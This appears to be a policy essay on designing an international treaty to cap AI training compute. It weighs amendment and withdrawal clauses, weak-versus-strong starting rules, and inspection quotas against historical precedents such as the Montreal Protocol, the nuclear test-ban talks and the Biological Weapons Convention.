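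In 2006, an American appeals court rejected an environmental group's argument that a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol bound the US Environmental Protection Agency. The decision concerned exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court held that it was a political commitment that American courts could not enforce, and added that treating it as binding would raise constitutional questions about letting an international body make domestic law. The case did not concern the protocol's formal adjustments, but opponents of a compute agreement would cite it.

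Some treaties protect consent by letting a state opt out of a change. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, so the moratorium does not bind it, and Norwegian ships still hunt whales. Whale stocks can survive one such exception, but a compute ceiling would fail if the United States or China opted out. Finke instead protects consent by leaving the final decision on new conditions to the parties rather than the new organisation, which brings back the risk of deadlock.

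A better answer is to limit the delegation in advance. The agreement could require new ratification before the ceiling falls below 10²² FLOP or drops more than tenfold within two years. Legislatures would then know the strictest rule they were accepting, which answers most of the objection.

The objection to the Director-General's power over research still stands. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General could forbid teaching and publication on a subject for 30 days before any government had approved the ban. The best defence of this power is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous idea once it is public. But the power restricts speech, and a legislature cannot set a numerical limit on it in advance.

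### Leaving

A government that cannot accept a change can withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START require three months' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Among the compute proposals, Finke suggests four months, Miotti six, and the MIRI draft twelve.

Finke's figure reflects a concern that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up with the parties, who would then need to leave quickly. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. A longer notice period gives the remaining parties more time to react, provided inspections continue until it ends.

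The MIRI draft unusually requires a state to hand over or disable all its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips before it leaves. It would then remain open to military action, like any other country outside the agreement. These terms would deter most countries, but if the United States or China left because it wanted to train larger models, it would hardly surrender the chips first. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions some ways to make exit physically harder, such as switches that let each power disable the other's data centres, or placing important hardware in third countries. Governments would have to adopt these measures from the start, because a state already thinking of leaving would not agree to them.

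A compute agreement should specify that if a state suspends its notice of withdrawal and later revives it, the notice period starts again from the beginning. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day remained. Many governments rejected this claim, but inspectors had no access to North Korea either way.

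Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, notice from one power ended the treaty for all. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits on battleships lapsed two years later. A compute agreement would probably collapse in the same way if the United States or China left, whatever its text provided. The two governments could put inspections and chip registers in a separate agreement with a longer notice period. If the limits lapsed, each government would be free to train larger models but could still see how many chips the other had and where they were. American and Russian inspectors could no longer do this for each other's missiles when New START expired.

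## Starting with weak rules or strong ones

Amendment procedures would matter less if the first agreement already contained the rules the parties later needed. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement like theirs does not exist yet, so governments are more likely to start with a modest one, such as a duty to declare large training runs. A modest agreement could lead to a stronger one, because officials would learn to work together and have records to build on. But governments could also decide that the modest agreement had dealt with the problem and not pursue a stronger one.

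### Why rules harden without changing

Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that international rules on technology tend to be too weak both early and late in a technology's life, but for different reasons.

When a technology is new, a few states own most of the laboratories, factories and patents. They expect most of the benefits, while other states mostly see the risks, so the two groups want different rules. States with strong cyberwarfare forces, for example, are less keen to limit cyberwarfare than states without them. Governments are also unsure what the technology does, whether engineers can make it work and whether it will be profitable. Those that guess differently will disagree about what an agreement is worth. Because of these disagreements, governments settle for declarations and guidelines.

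Both obstacles shrink as the technology spreads and people gain experience with it, which makes binding agreements easier to reach. By then, however, companies, regulators and users have adapted to the technology and the existing rules, so a new approach would be expensive. The early guidelines add to this lock-in because states usually build binding rules on them instead of starting again. Rabitz concludes that the rules gain legal force over time while their content hardly changes.

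The theory extends what David Collingridge called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Rabitz adds a political obstacle to early control, since states with unequal capacities might disagree even if they all knew the same facts.

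Rabitz does not estimate the speeds of the two processes, which determine how long states have to act. If states could agree on strong rules after five years and lock-in took twenty, they would have fifteen years, but they would have no time if lock-in came first. He presents the theory as a general tendency and allows for exceptions, such as when states trade concessions on unrelated issues.

For AI, Rabitz points to deep uncertainty and the concentration of research in a few countries. Neither seems likely to fade as soon as he expects. Each generation of models has new abilities that create more uncertainty, and the rising cost of the largest training runs may keep them concentrated. Concentration could also help at first, because an agreement on training compute mainly needs the United States and China, though other states would then have less reason to like the result.

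### Synthetic biology and nuclear safety

Rabitz illustrates the early stage with synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, and parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted decisions that mostly repeat existing commitments. A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research. Poorer countries want access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has avoided international rules that would burden its companies.

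In Rabitz's counterfactual, stronger rules would let more countries share the benefits and prepare for accidents. That may be right, but the fact that states have something to gain doesn't establish that uncertainty and inequality hold them back, since governments might care more about other things. The case also provides no evidence about lock-in yet, since Rabitz finds no sign of it in this field.

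Rabitz uses nuclear safety as his example of the late stage. A 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material turned guidelines from the 1970s into law. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments quickly adopted two conventions, on notifying other countries of an accident and on helping them respond, which also drew on existing guidelines. The IAEA had published non-binding safety standards in 1978, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 turned technical provisions of this kind into law. Rabitz argues that without lock-in, states would have created stronger international oversight.

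Wilkinson and colleagues use Chernobyl to argue, more hopefully, that a disaster can produce binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The two accounts are compatible because the accident changed the rules' legal status much more than their content.

The nuclear counterfactual is only partly convincing. Rabitz cites the view that the rules are weak because they follow the nuclear industry's preferences, and an industry can have such preferences without any lock-in. Better evidence of lock-in comes from after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring owners to improve existing reactors to meet stricter safety objectives. In 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. A stronger rule was therefore available, and the reactors already built made it expensive, which is consistent with lock-in. There is no comparable evidence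 that governments would ever have accepted an international safety regulator.

### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 show what can happen when governments leave out the part of an agreement that is hardest to verify. James Goodby, a former American diplomat, recounts that Soviet and Western scientists agreed on a monitoring system in 1958 and that the governments came close to a treaty in 1960. Meanwhile, the nuclear powers observed an informal moratorium, which held for nearly three years until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023).

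The main dispute was about underground tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events. An American participant says in an oral history (ADST, 2016) that Washington would not accept any plan without such visits. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than three visits a year as spying.

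| Date | Soviet offer, inspections a year | American demand |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | None | 12 to 20 |
| November 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
| July 1963 | None | Inspections still required for a full ban |

The dates and figures come from a chronology in TIME, the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* and a letter by the American negotiator Arthur Dean. Daley calls the figures of three and seven inspections political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. That is mostly right, but the earlier American figures had a technical basis. Dean (1963) explains in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections. The American maximum of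 20 inspections corresponded to 100 events. By the same rule, seven inspections would have been enough for only 35 events.

The difference between three and seven inspections a year also mattered for detection. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 60 unidentified events and inspectors had chosen events at random, three inspections would have had a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one test. Seven would have had a 47 per cent chance, and twelve a 69 per cent chance. Dean thought the United States would never dare to use its last inspection, so a quota of two or three a year would really amount to one.

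The Soviet offer was also unclear. Khrushchev used the term "invitational" inspections in his memorandum, and Dean could not tell whether inspectors would have had an unquestioned right to go. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he accepted an American offer of two to four inspections, but Dean denied having made that offer. By July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn his own offer of two or three inspections.

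The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the proposed ban. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspections. The negotiators agreed within 12 days on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests, came 33 years later.

The limited treaty probably did not displace a full ban in 1963. Khrushchev was refusing all inspections, and a treaty with only three would have had little chance in the US Senate. Its later effects are harder to defend. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, so governments came under less pressure to go further. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission started preparing larger underground tests the same month the treaty was signed. Both superpowers later carried out more tests underground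 than they had in all environments before 1963. The treaty also gave governments no practice in inspection, which a full ban would need.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but created no inspectorate. Parties are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting each other. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the programme came to light through defectors rather than through the convention.

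Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to strengthen it in small steps. At review conferences in 1986 and 1991, they agreed to exchange information each year about laboratories, disease outbreaks and past programmes. Parties are politically expected, but not legally required, to take part. Nobody checks the reports, and many parties do not submit them. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets, and the talks collapsed. Daley cites disputes over biodefence and export controls as further reasons. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to propose new measures, including on verification, by the end of 2025 if possible. In August 2026, Daley wrote that the convention still had no standing verification regime.

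The three-question test suggests that the Biological Weapons Convention, though weak, did not take the place of a stronger agreement. The Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors in 1972, so the realistic alternative was no treaty. Using the convention also did little to make inspections harder to add later, since there was no staff or equipment to replace. The biotechnology industry had grown by 2001 and had more secrets to protect than in 1972, but it would have had them without the convention.

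The history of chemical weapons complicates this. Negotiators had separated chemical weapons from biological ones because a chemical ban looked harder, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. For two decades chemical weapons had no comparable treaty, only an old ban on their use. The treaty that followed had the strongest inspection rights in any global agreement. Perhaps strong rules were easier to write because no weak treaty was already in place. But Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s and the end of the Cold War also pushed governments to act, and chemical plants are easier to inspect than biological ones. A single comparison cannot separate these causes.

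### Testing the methods first

In 1976 governments at the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. The group had no authority to negotiate a nuclear test ban, but it designed a worldwide network and tested it in three large trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When test-ban negotiations opened in 1994, diplomats could build the treaty's monitoring system from concepts the group had developed and tested, and they finished the text in under three years.

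The political will for a ban came from the end of the Cold War, but because of the trials, disagreements about monitoring could no longer hold up the talks for years. The joint study of 1958 also brought together scientists from both sides, but it took less than two months and worked less well. Soon afterwards, new American test data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to identify than the experts had assumed, and Soviet officials saw the American request for changes as a retreat from the deal. A group that expects to revise its results can adjust to such findings more easily.

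### Why the Montreal Protocol deepened

The Montreal Protocol on ozone also started modestly, with an agreement to halve the use of the main ozone-depleting gases, but within five years its parties had agreed to phase the gases out. It grew out of a 1985 convention that committed governments to research and cooperation without requiring any cuts. Refrigerators, air conditioners and foam factories had depended on the gases for decades, so the rules should have changed very little according to Rabitz's theory.

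The Montreal Protocol's rules changed so much partly because the parties could strengthen them using provisions they already had. The protocol already limited production, required yearly data and restricted trade with countries outside it, so the parties mainly had to change numbers and dates, and they had a fast procedure for doing that. A full nuclear test ban or a verified ban on biological weapons needed inspectors, which the original treaties had not provided for.

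British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1988 an international panel had linked it to CFCs. The Montreal Protocol required regular scientific assessments, so governments had to keep reviewing the evidence. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had substitutes to sell and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India then joined.

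| Condition | Montreal Protocol | 1963 test ban | Biological Weapons Convention | Declaration pact on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger rules could use existing machinery | Yes | No, inspections were missing | No, inspections were missing | Only if it includes visits |
| Evidence of harm stayed visible | Yes | Less so once fallout declined | Rarely | Uncertain |
| Powerful groups gained from stricter rules | Makers of substitutes | Few | Few | Few |
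| A single cheater could gain a lot | No | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly a great deal |

The last column is a guess about an agreement that does not exist. Negotiators control only its first row, because they can put a small version of the necessary machinery into the first text but cannot invent a substitute for large training runs.

### Four ways to begin

A pact that only required declarations would be the easiest to sign. It would produce lists of data centres and a routine for exchanging them. Without visits, the declarations would resemble the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody checks. Governments could improve the pact with little effort by allowing each other a few visits a year to declared sites. These would catch few violations, but they would establish the right to enter and give both sides practice with inspections. To avoid another argument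 over whether to allow three visits or seven, negotiators could borrow Dean's approach and fix a ratio, such as one visit for every five declared sites, so that the number grew with the industry.

Joint technical trials would require even less of governments. Daley suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises, in which chip makers, laboratories and independent scientists test what a monitoring system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. For example, American and Chinese engineers could put the same power sensors on the same servers and compare the measurement errors. Without a treaty, leaders would find it harder to claim that they had solved the problem. They could still use the trials as an excuse for delay, and Daley warns that an agreement on compute cannot wait twenty years. He wants short cycles of trials whose results the participants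 can revise.

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual, six-stage path that starts with declarations and would reach a full agreement in the fourth stage. The last two stages are preparing for superintelligence and then building it safely. The order makes sense because each stage supplies information or equipment for the next. But the outline has no dates, and nothing obliges a government that has reached the second stage to begin the third, in which the two sides would negotiate limits. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 resembles an early step on this path but does not commit either government to a later one.

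Delay is also expensive on this path, because the restrictions on research begin only with the full agreement. If each of the first three stages took two years and training efficiency tripled every year, developers would need

3⁶ = 729

times less compute for the same capability by the time the ceiling took effect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one that would have taken about 7 × 10²⁶ at the start. The drafters would have to choose a much lower ceiling or move faster. One way to keep the process going would be to make progress the default. The number of visits might double each year, for instance, unless both governments agreed to stop it.

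The remaining option is to wait for a crisis and keep a text ready.

### Before or after the crisis

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues against building international institutions until political incentives favour them. He says the United States needs little from other countries to regulate AI and would distrust anything led by China, while smaller powers have no leverage. Governments also disagree about how important AI is. As evidence, he cites the muted reaction to an American plan that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips. He thinks India and the EU should have fought hard over their places.

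Leicht's best argument is that negotiations take years, and governments keep changing their minds about AI in the meantime. The EU's AI Act began as technical product regulation. When AI became a major political issue, national leaders took over, reopened compromises that officials had reached on other grounds, and almost let the act fail. An international body designed around today's worries could run into the same problems. Leicht therefore recommends narrow, modular proposals that leaders could adopt in whole or in part at a late-night crisis summit.

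Wilkinson and colleagues also want ready-made texts, but they conclude from their case studies that crisis responses work best when institutions are already in place. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 could act at once, and governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board. After the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, Britain strengthened its national cyber defences, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly improvised.

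Three cases chosen for their variety cannot prove a general rule, and the pandemic shows that having an institution is not enough. The World Health Organization had existed for over seventy years but could not enforce anything. Wilkinson and colleagues list other conditions that helped in 2008: the harm hit all major economies, its cause was fairly clear, and a few officials had the authority to act. An AI accident that hurt one country, and might have been caused by its rival, would meet few of these conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that poorer countries had little say in the financial rules written after 2008 but had to accept them.

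Leicht's examples support early preparation more than he suggests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 needed no inspectorate because battleships were easy to see. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he considers the most useful model, relied on IAEA inspectors with decades of experience. A compute agreement negotiated in a crisis would also need inspectors, and governments would not have time to train them during the negotiations.

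Separating technical capacity from political authority narrows the disagreement. Leicht's argument about timing applies mainly to bodies with a mandate, because leaders will want to change the mandate. It applies much less to tested sensors, chip records and trained staff, which would be useful under many different agreements. Governments can prepare these without agreeing on AI's main danger. The seismologists in Geneva did similar preparation without agreement on a test ban.

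The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty shows why a ready text is not enough to secure inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote that they wanted progress on arms control. American and British officials had already drafted a comprehensive ban with inspections and a limited ban without them that August. The following July, the negotiators took the limited draft and changed two clauses. If a crisis made a compute agreement possible before anyone had tested how to inspect a data centre, leaders would face a similar choice, and they could sign only the draft without inspections within days.
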